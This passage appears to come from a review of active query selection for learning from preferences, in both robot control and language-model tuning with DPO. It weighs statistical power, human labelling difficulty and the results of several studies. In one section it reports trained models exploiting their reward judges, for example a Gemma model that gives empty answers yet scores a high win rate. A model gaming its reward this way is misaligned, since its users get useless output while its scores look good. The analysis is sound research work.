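UBP2, a method from June 2026, uses uncertainty both to plan and to select queries. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and simulates many possible action sequences. It favours sequences with high predicted reward, but also those for which its models of the reward, the environment and the long-term value are uncertain. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once the queries run out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

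UBP2 ranks query pairs from the whole replay buffer, favouring those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. High predicted reward is another way to define relevance, because it identifies behaviour that the agent is likely to move towards, which may differ from what it does now.

The experiments in *UBP2* cover ten Meta-World tasks. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises it. The full method scored 76.1, compared with 62.6 for a version that doesn't use uncertainty for planning or selection. RUNE, which doesn't plan, scored 60.8.

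An ablation tested several combinations of the uses of uncertainty, with five runs per task. The table shows how much the average score changed when each use was turned on and the others were held fixed.

| Switched on | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Reward uncertainty in planning | −2.7, +0.6 or +3.5 |
| Environment uncertainty in planning | +3.0, +6.3 or +6.6 |
| Long-term value uncertainty in planning | +1.8, +2.1 or +4.7 |
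| UBP2's query selection | +6.8 |

UBP2's use of reward uncertainty in planning resembles RUNE's bonus, and it made little difference on average. On Door Open, the full method scored 70.7, while the version without reward uncertainty scored 84.5. UBP2's query selection raised the score on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the average gain came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the score rose from 11.2 to 36.4.

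In this system, choosing better queries therefore helped more than exploring where the reward was uncertain. But the gain may not come from uncertainty, because the selection rule also favors high predicted reward. A comparison with the standard rules suggests that predicted reward accounts for much of the gain. On Door Open, entropy sampling had an average success rate of 0.1%, possibly because it chose near-ties between poor attempts. UBP2's rule would rank those low however uncertain their outcome was.

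## How far can few runs and simulated teachers be trusted?

Three to ten runs per rule can reveal a large difference between selection rules, but most of the reported gains are modest, so some of the apparent variation between tasks may be chance. Simulated teachers raise a separate problem, because people find it hard to choose between clips that look alike, which uncertainty-based rules often pick. Few studies have asked people to answer both selected and random queries. Their results range from no advantage for selection to a clear advantage, and the clearest advantage comes from a small problem with only 15 questions per method.

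### What five or ten runs can detect

Suppose an experimenter compares uniform and disagreement sampling on a task where returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 150. Hu and colleagues measured about this much variation on Walker-walk, 163 for PEBBLE and 133 for QPA. With n runs for each rule, the 95% interval around the measured difference is

± t × 150 × √(2/n)

The multiplier t is larger when there are fewer runs to estimate the variation from. It is 2.31 with five runs per rule and 2.10 with ten, so the interval is about ±219 points with five and ±141 with ten.

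If disagreement sampling truly gained 100 points, a standard significance test would detect this in about 15% of experiments with five runs per rule and 29% with ten. The experiments that detected the gain would also overestimate it. With five runs, a measured gain usually has to exceed 219 points to count as significant, more than twice the true gain.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, sets out the usual calculation for planning an experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, it comes to

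runs per rule ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / gain)²

Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The table applies this to two levels of variation. The second is roughly the level Hu and colleagues measured on Quadruped-walk.

| Standard deviation between runs | Interval with 5 runs per rule | Interval with 10 runs per rule | Runs per rule needed to detect a gain of 100 |
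|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±219 | ±141 | 36 |
| 300 | ±438 | ±282 | 142 |

PEBBLE and B-Pref found their advantage for uncertainty-based rules on the same task, Quadruped-walk, with ten runs per rule. If their runs varied as much as those of Hu and colleagues, the advantage was either very large or partly luck. It appeared at three budgets, which makes pure luck less likely.

The number of runs needed also depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran each baseline method 20 times on each of eight tasks. With three runs, the methods' intervals overlapped so much that their ranking was unclear. The average interval width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and on most tasks further runs narrowed the intervals little. But on three of the harder tasks the width was still about 30% with ten runs.

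### Differences that aren't there

Few runs can also produce a statistically significant difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two groups of five runs on a running robot, using the same code with different random seeds. A t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031), as did a bootstrap interval, which put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had reported a similar case, in which two groups of five runs of one algorithm differed with a p-value of 0.0016.

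When two algorithms perform equally well, a test at the 95% confidence level should still find a difference 5% of the time. In experiments by Colas and colleagues, the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time with five runs. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs, because a small sample represents the full range of outcomes poorly. B-Pref's confidence intervals come from a bootstrap over ten runs, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

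Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If one run in ten fails completely, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all succeed, and the method will look more reliable than it is.

### How much of the variation between tasks is chance?

Several studies concluded that selection helps on some tasks and not on others. Chance would produce this pattern even if the gain were the same on every task. If the true gain were 100 points, with a standard deviation of 150 between runs and five runs per rule, selection would appear to do worse than random queries on about one task in seven and to gain more than 200 points on another one in seven.

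If selection had no effect on any of ten tasks, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one task showed a significant difference. Showing that the gain differs between two tasks is harder than showing a gain on either one. With the same variation and five runs per rule, the two gains would have to be about 284 points apart to show a difference. Clarke's explanations based on easy tasks and rare behaviour may still be right, but the mixed results support them less than they seem to.

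Combining tasks makes better use of the runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a typical paper with 3 to 10 runs would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, still needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became small. Using the median, it took 25 runs to show reliably that one algorithm was 25% better than another, and 100 runs to show a 10% improvement.

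The interquartile mean of all runs on all games detected the same improvements with far fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting it with an interval from a bootstrap that resamples each game's runs separately. The bootstrap gave good intervals with ten runs per game, partly because it uses all the games at once.

They also rechecked published results on six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. Most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on, and the authors concluded that many of the claimed improvements were spurious. Those algorithms learned from the true reward. Learning from preferences adds more sources of variation, such as which queries the system draws and the reward model's initial weights.

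In the example with a true gain of 100 points per task, ten tasks with five runs each would give an interval of about ±60 around the average gain. That is narrow enough to detect that selection helps on average across those tasks, but it would not show which tasks benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability that one method beats another in a single run. For a gain of 100 points and a standard deviation of 150, this probability is about 68%. Someone who can train only one agent would therefore do worse with the better rule about a third of the time.

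### Biases that more runs don't remove

Experimenters usually tune a system's settings, such as batch size and learning rate, while using one selection rule. If they then switch to uniform sampling and keep those settings, the original rule has an advantage. Such settings can affect return. Shin and colleagues, for example, attributed a drop in return to settings tuned for ten queries per round. A fair comparison would put equal effort into tuning the settings for each rule.

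Tuning can also inflate the reported score by chance. Suppose researchers try four settings for a new rule, with five runs each and a standard deviation of 150, and the settings make no real difference. The best of the four averages will exceed the true average by about 69 points on average. If they try only one setting for uniform sampling, the new rule will appear about 69 points better even if it is no better. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several random seeds and then testing the chosen setting on new ones, which removes this bias.

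A test on a single task, such as B-Pref's comparison on Quadruped or *LEMUR*'s on Cheetah, doesn't show whether another task would give the same ranking. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected 250 runs of every combination of algorithm, settings and task, and found that conclusions based on tuning with only some of the tasks varied widely depending on which tasks were used.

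*UBP2* and *OPRIDE* may favour the selection rules they propose, because they include disagreement sampling only as a baseline. Hejna and Sadigh had less reason to favour either method when they compared disagreement with uniform sampling in an appendix, although their system used disagreement by default. Authors may also leave out ablations that found no effect, in which case the published tests overstate the gain.

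### How many answers does selection save?

Someone who pays for answers needs to know how many answers a selection rule saves at the same return. Measuring this requires separate runs at several query budgets. The first 200 queries of an 800-query run can't replace a 200-query run, because the system spreads its queries over training differently under the two budgets.

Suppose the runs gave these invented average returns:

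| Queries | Random queries | Selected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 350 |
| 200 | 450 | 550 |
| 400 | 600 | 680 |
| 800 | 700 | 720 |

With random queries, the agent needs a budget of 400 answers to reach a return of 600. With selected queries, it passes 600 somewhere between 200 and 400 answers, and linear interpolation gives about 277. By that estimate, selection saves about 123 answers, or 31%.

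Selecting queries can let the teacher answer a quarter fewer of them, even when the gain in return is tiny. At a budget of 800 answers, selection raises return by only 20 points, which most papers would report as no difference. But selected queries reach a return of 700 after about 600 answers, while random queries need 800.

The number of queries saved is hardest to measure where the learning curves are flat. With five runs and a standard deviation of 150 points, each average return has a standard error of about 67 points. Between 400 and 800 random queries, the return rises by only 0.25 points per query, so an error of 67 points shifts the estimated number of queries by 268. On the steeper stretch between 200 and 400 queries, the same error shifts it by 89. The saving should therefore be measured at a target return on the steep part of the curve and reported with its own uncertainty interval.

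Pace and colleagues came closest to this measure, with savings of 34% to 42% on three tasks. For comparison, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) measured how many queries a single demonstration saved. Ten queries plus one demonstration worked as well as 30 queries alone for a simulated driver, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for a robot arm.

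Some queries also take longer to answer than others. If random queries take four seconds each, roughly as they did for the contractors in 2017, 400 of them take about 27 minutes. The 277 selected queries in the example would take just as long at 5.8 seconds each. Counting the answers saved is therefore misleading if selected queries take much longer to answer.

### Why people struggle with selected queries

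Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, asked people to compare pairs of clips whose true returns differed by varying amounts. For a running robot, for example, participants were told to prefer the clip in which it ran faster. As the gap in true return shrank, people's answers matched the true reward less often.

Disagreement sampling can make this worse. Mu and colleagues show that it favours pairs with similar returns if the reward models' estimates scatter equally around the true value for every clip. This is because the Bradley-Terry formula is steepest at even odds. If two models' estimates of the difference in return between two clips are 0.2 apart, their predicted probabilities differ by about 0.05 near 50% but only 0.018 near 90%, so the variance of the predictions is almost eight times as large for the near-tie. Information gain also favours near-ties, but by a factor of about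 three.

The assumption of equal scatter is doubtful because an ensemble usually disagrees more about unfamiliar behaviour. A query showing a new kind of movement can therefore rank above one comparing familiar movements that are nearly tied.

Simulated teachers usually don't reflect the difficulty of close comparisons. B-Pref's Mistake teacher, for instance, is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. Mu and colleagues built a teacher that answers at random when the full episodes behind two clips have nearly equal returns. Their method, which favours pairs of clearly different behaviours, did better than PEBBLE and RUNE in most of their tests. Both baselines used disagreement sampling, so the results don't show whether random queries would have worked better with this teacher.

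*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two aims. Its system uses the pairs that the teacher declines to judge to learn which clips are too alike. It then filters out most such pairs and uses disagreement to choose among the rest. With a simulated teacher that skips similar clips, it had the highest average score in 17 of 18 comparisons over six runs. But the method also changes how the system represents clips, so the filter may not explain the whole gain.

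Mistakes reduce how much information an answer can carry. If a person gets 5% of random queries wrong, each answer can carry at most 0.71 bits. If the same person gets 20% of selected queries wrong, the limit falls to 0.28 bits. The limit for random queries is then about 2.6 times as high, but their answers rarely come near it because the reward model can often predict them. Selected queries could therefore still be more informative.

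People can be much less reliable than that. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human preferences on a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen and found that 60% contradicted the true reward in one dataset and 55% in another. Guessing would give 50%, so the people may have judged by something the reward doesn't measure.

Human teachers also get tired and change their standards as they label, whereas a simulated teacher's standards stay the same. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of how people label robot behaviour, three participants said that comparing similar attempts at a simple task bored and exhausted them. Another had decided that the robot must never knock over the can it was supposed to pick up, but changed his mind about how much that mattered after seeing it push the can over and still grab it.

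### Which questions do people find easy?

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether information gain produces easier questions than volume removal, a rule that looks for queries whose possible answers all seem equally likely. When a query offers two options, volume removal ranks queries in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction. The study therefore also compares information gain with a form of entropy sampling, using human participants.

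Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a person to compare a clip with itself is an optimal query under volume removal, because the answer is completely unpredictable. It is the worst possible query under information gain, because the person would be as unsure of the answer as the robot.

Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them.

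- People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- On both simulated tasks, they more often reported being able to tell the two options apart.
- At the end, the experimenters showed participants the behaviour learned from each set of answers on the simulated tasks. They significantly preferred the result of information gain.

The text gives significance levels but not the size of the differences. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) appears to be an earlier report of the same study, so the two don't count as separate evidence. Neither rule picks queries at random, so the study shows that one form of selection suits people better than another but doesn't show that selection beats uniform sampling.

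### Selected against random queries, with people

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, made that comparison only with simulated users. Their robot arm uses an ensemble of three neural networks and picks queries by information gain. Each of the 500 users gave one demonstration and then answered ten queries. Selected queries led to significantly better movements than random ones, but with 500 users, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

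Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 real participants, five on each of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. Each person taught the robot with four complete methods, using six interactions per method. For the new method, these were two demonstrations, two physical corrections and two preference queries. The new method generally produced better movements than the other three, but the study had no version with random queries, so it can't show what selecting the two queries contributed.

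Two other studies did compare information gain with random queries using real participants. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants rated the robot's final behaviour. Information gain was an estimated 1.95 times as likely as random queries to earn the better rating, or about two wins in three comparisons. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05.

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people ranked several clips at a time instead of comparing two. They answered 15 queries from each rule and ten random ones used as a test. In a spacecraft-landing task with 24 participants, the system learned to predict people's rankings significantly faster from selected queries. In a task where a robot arm handled a banana, with 13 pairs of participants, the two rules reached similar accuracy after 15 queries. The researchers attributed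 this to an easier task in which the clips differed in only a few ways.

In the trial closest to deep reinforcement learning, which Shin and colleagues ran with six volunteers, neither disagreement nor information gain had a meaningful advantage.

### How far do these studies carry over?

Bıyık and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three or four features that the designers supply, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, so the robot only has to learn the weights. With so few weights, it can easily represent its uncertainty with many random samples and update them after every answer. A deep reward model has thousands of weights and must also learn the relevant features. Deep methods usually use three networks to represent the possible rewards, and they often choose 100 queries at once.

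The simpler setting therefore gives selection better estimates of uncertainty than Atari or MuJoCo would. But selection can help less there, because answers to a few random queries may be enough to determine three or four weights, as the banana task suggests.

Information gain also avoids difficult questions only if the reward model can predict which questions people find difficult. A neural network might give two clips very different scores because of a small change in a joint angle that a viewer can't see. It would then predict a confident answer to a question where a person could only guess. Hejna and Sadigh saw this kind of pair when they used disagreement sampling with people. The mismatch is less likely in the simpler studies, which use features that people can see, such as speed and distance.

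A direct test would train deep reward models on human answers to selected and random queries. It could use the design from *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from unreliable answers. In that study, each of five people taught two systems at the same time, with clips from both shuffled so that nobody knew which system a question came from. In a test of selection rules, the two systems would differ only in how they choose queries. Recording the time spent and questions skipped under each rule would show whether fewer answers also mean less work.

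## Does the same hold for language models?

The same largely holds for language models. In the most direct recent test, choosing queries by a language model's uncertainty did not consistently beat choosing them at random. Other studies report large savings, but most of these came from selection rules that use more than uncertainty, or from comparisons that put random selection at a disadvantage.

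### How the setting differs

For a language model, a query is a prompt with two responses. The 2017 loop applies here too, with the language model in place of the agent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model so that preferred responses become more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with a fixed reference copy. The change in a response's log-probability relative to that copy acts as an implicit reward.

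In online DPO, the model being trained writes the responses, so the teacher always judges its current behaviour, as Hu and colleagues recommended for robots. Even random queries are therefore relevant. The model also starts with broad knowledge from pre-training, so it may need only small adjustments, in which case selecting queries carefully would help less.

### A direct test in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). It used 10,000 examples for each of three goals. The examples for harmlessness and helpfulness came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and those for general instruction following came from UltraFeedback. The teachers that supplied the preferences were versions of GPT-5 and three reward models, namely DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong)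 and Beaver (specialised in safety). Each setting had three runs.

Their active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model gives its own sampled responses a low probability. Among the responses to these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The baseline labels the same number of pairs, drawn at random.

The main measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to the reference copy's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, where the same GPT-5 model labelled the pairs and judged the responses.

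| Judge | Random pairs | Active rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |

Across all 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10. The active rule's four largest leads, of 18 to 23 points, all came in combinations where the random runs varied by about 20 points or more. Random selection had two leads of about 20 points in combinations where runs varied by less than 3. It also won all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge. Oh and colleagues describe the active rule's improvements as negligible, but the results in their tables are, if anything, slightly worse for it than that.

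The active rule also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selecting queries and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. That 20-fold increase is hard to justify when a program supplies the labels, but it might matter less when people do. If a cycle covers a batch of 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, the extra computation adds under three seconds per label, while a person may need minutes to compare two long responses.

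### High win rates from damaged models

Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and found that the win rate could rise while accuracy fell. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B for harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, random selection reached a win rate of 97.9% but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. The active rule reached 96.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

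In the most extreme example, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps of training with the Beaver judge. By step 500, it gave empty responses to all 16 test prompts, and its win rate was above 70%. Beaver judges safety, and it may have preferred empty responses because they can't be harmful. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DeBERTa, responded with a remark about an election. As with the spinning arm in the Reacher task, training produced behaviour that the reward model scored wrongly.

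Active selection might still be worthwhile if it prevented such collapses. On harmlessness with Gemma-2B, random selection lost 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while the active rule lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings. But on UltraFeedback, each rule lost more than 9 points on average in three of nine combinations.

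These averages probably reflect single failed runs. Three runs would average a loss of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost none. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapse, all three runs in a setting would avoid it about 30% of the time, so a few settings without a collapse are weak evidence that a rule prevents it.

### Which pairs did the rule choose?

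Only the first step of the active rule selects for uncertainty. The second step picks the pairs on which the model already has the strongest preference, which is the opposite of entropy sampling. The rule adapts a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026), which combines human and AI labels, describes their method as choosing the pairs whose order the model is least certain about. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama-2.

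The direction matters because in DPO, as with a reward model, an answer that the model predicted changes it little. If the model gives one response a 95% chance and that probability is correct, the update is scaled by 0.05 in 95% of cases and by 0.95 in the rest, or about 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 at even odds. Selecting queries with a large gap in the model's own implicit reward therefore tends to teach it little.

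Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and list this as a limitation. Their result is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against ensemble disagreement, which they didn't test.

### Ensembles that agree too much

Disagreement sampling had already failed on a language task four years earlier. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned a language model with 417 million parameters into a reward model, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human answer to one of them, up to 4,096 answers in total.

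Gleave and Irving tried three rules over five runs: disagreement sampling, entropy sampling, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and follows its scores. None led to significantly better predictions of human preferences than random selection. They contrasted this with the 2017 control experiments, which they read as showing a gain on about three-quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues described their own 2017 results less favourably.

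To find the cause, Gleave and Irving replaced the human teacher with a model trained on all the human answers. They knew this model's exact preference probabilities, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so disagreement was a poor guide to where the reward model was inaccurate.

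Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Every member started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in its new final layer and its resampled answers. Pre-training saves labels because the model can stay close to a good starting point, but this also keeps the members alike. The trade-off doesn't arise for control agents, because their reward models usually start from random weights. Gleave and Irving suggest training several smaller language models from scratch, or otherwise building uncertainty into pre-training.

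*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, and its results support part of this explanation. Model size and initialisation had the largest effect on performance, and most earlier work could have performed better with different design choices.

### The gains of 2024

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first substantial benefit from active selection in tuning a language model. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a rule picked two for a simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro, to compare. The rater's choices trained a reward model while Gemini Nano itself stayed fixed. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of a response as input. For evaluation, the simulated rater compared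 an ordinary response with the one the reward model scored highest among 100 new responses.

One rule, infomax, is disagreement sampling. Another, double Thompson sampling, draws two ensemble members at random and pairs the response that each scores highest, so it compares only responses that at least one member ranks first.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000 queries. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept refining scores for responses that the evidence already suggested were poor. Information gain had the same weakness with the food-collecting robot.

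The test also put random selection at a disadvantage. Success depended on recognising the best of 100 responses, but a random pair would include two of the top five only about once in 500 draws. Most random queries compared ordinary responses, which the reward model would never have to choose between. In online DPO, the responses change as the model trains, so random pairs come from its current responses.

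*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced BAL-PM, a method that favours pairs the preference model is uncertain about. To make the selection more varied, it also favours prompts that increase the entropy of the set of prompts chosen so far. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one set of human comparisons and 68% fewer on another.

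Information gain without the prompt term did not help on the Reddit summaries, in line with Gleave and Irving's result. Many comparisons in that pool share a prompt, so random selection often repeats prompts, and part of BAL-PM's saving probably comes from avoiding this repetition. The study measured how well the models predicted human preferences but did not test whether a language model trained on those predictions would improve.

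### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work by the Google DeepMind group reported a larger reduction in the number of answers needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model as simulated answers arrived. Gemma wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and disagreement sampling with an ensemble of 100 small networks chose the pair to compare. With fewer than 20,000 answers, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. The group also projects a 1,000-fold reduction at a million answers, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

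The tenfold gain doesn't isolate the effect of query selection, because the two systems differed in other ways. The conventional system collected all its responses from the initial model, while the new one learned continuously and used a modified training signal that prevented sudden drops in performance. The fair comparison is with the group's own online system, which chose two of the 16 responses at random to ask about. Asghari and colleagues write that selection brought an enormous gain of its own, but they show it only as a gap between curves and don't give a number.

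In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a query that a good rule can avoid because its answer would be nearly useless.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested double Thompson sampling under different conditions in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and it lost to random selection. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 models of very different quality and used another language model as the teacher. They then used the dataset from each selection rule to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks after DPO and measured on a single benchmark for the reward model.

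| How the pairs were chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS (one favourite, one least favourite) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (largest plausible quality gap) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 32B always beats Qwen 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 after DPO or 0.02 for reward models. By that standard, infomax did worse than random selection for DPO and about as well for reward models. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both, because it often compared two strong responses, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

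DRTS and DeltaUCB, the study's own rules, select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. With 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs, DPO produced better models than with 60,000 random ones. These rules use uncertainty, but the gap in quality between the two responses seems to matter more. Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses, which requires rating each one, gained 0.111 after DPO without any estimate of uncertainty. The method in the last row of the table used no labels.

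Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for the opposite choice because they aim to predict the preferred response in every pair. Suppose the plausible difference in score runs from 0.5 to 3.5 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.6 for another. The first range is much wider, but the same response scores higher throughout it. Only the second pair's order is still in doubt, so their rule selects near-ties like that one. They report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

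### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Source of the responses | Random baseline | Measure | Uncertainty-based rule against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving, 2022 | Fixed pool of summaries | Random pairs | Accuracy after 4,096 labels | No significant gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024 | 100 responses from an unchanging model | Two ordinary responses | Win rate of the best of 100 | About a tenth of the queries with double Thompson sampling |
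| BAL-PM, 2024 | Fixed pool | Random pairs, often with repeated prompts | Labels needed to predict preferences | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | 16 responses from the current model | Random pair of the 16 | Win rate | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Melikidze and colleagues, 2026 | 30 different models | Random pair of the 30 | Benchmarks | Worse after DPO, about equal for reward models (infomax) |
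| Oh and colleagues, 2026 | Current model | Random pairs | Win rate and benchmarks | No consistent gain |

A weak random baseline could account for much of the 2024 gains, but it can't explain why the studies by Asghari and Oh differ, because both drew random pairs from the current model. The studies differed in their selection rules, the number of candidates and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. They also used the answers differently, which may matter more.

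DPO trains directly on each labelled pair. A query can reveal a lot about the teacher's preferences and still be a poor training example, as often happens when the two responses are nearly equal. Asghari and colleagues use each answer to improve a reward model, which then scores many other responses, including some to prompts the teacher never saw. The language model trains on the best and worst of these, so a single informative answer can affect much more of its training. They also tried systems without a reward model and found them less competitive.

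This would explain why infomax roughly matched random selection for Melikidze and colleagues' reward models but fell behind after DPO. It doesn't explain why Gleave and Irving saw no gain even though they trained a reward model, so the quality of the ensemble probably matters too. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving the same selected pairs to DPO and to a system with a reward model, and repeating both with ensembles of 10 and 100 members.
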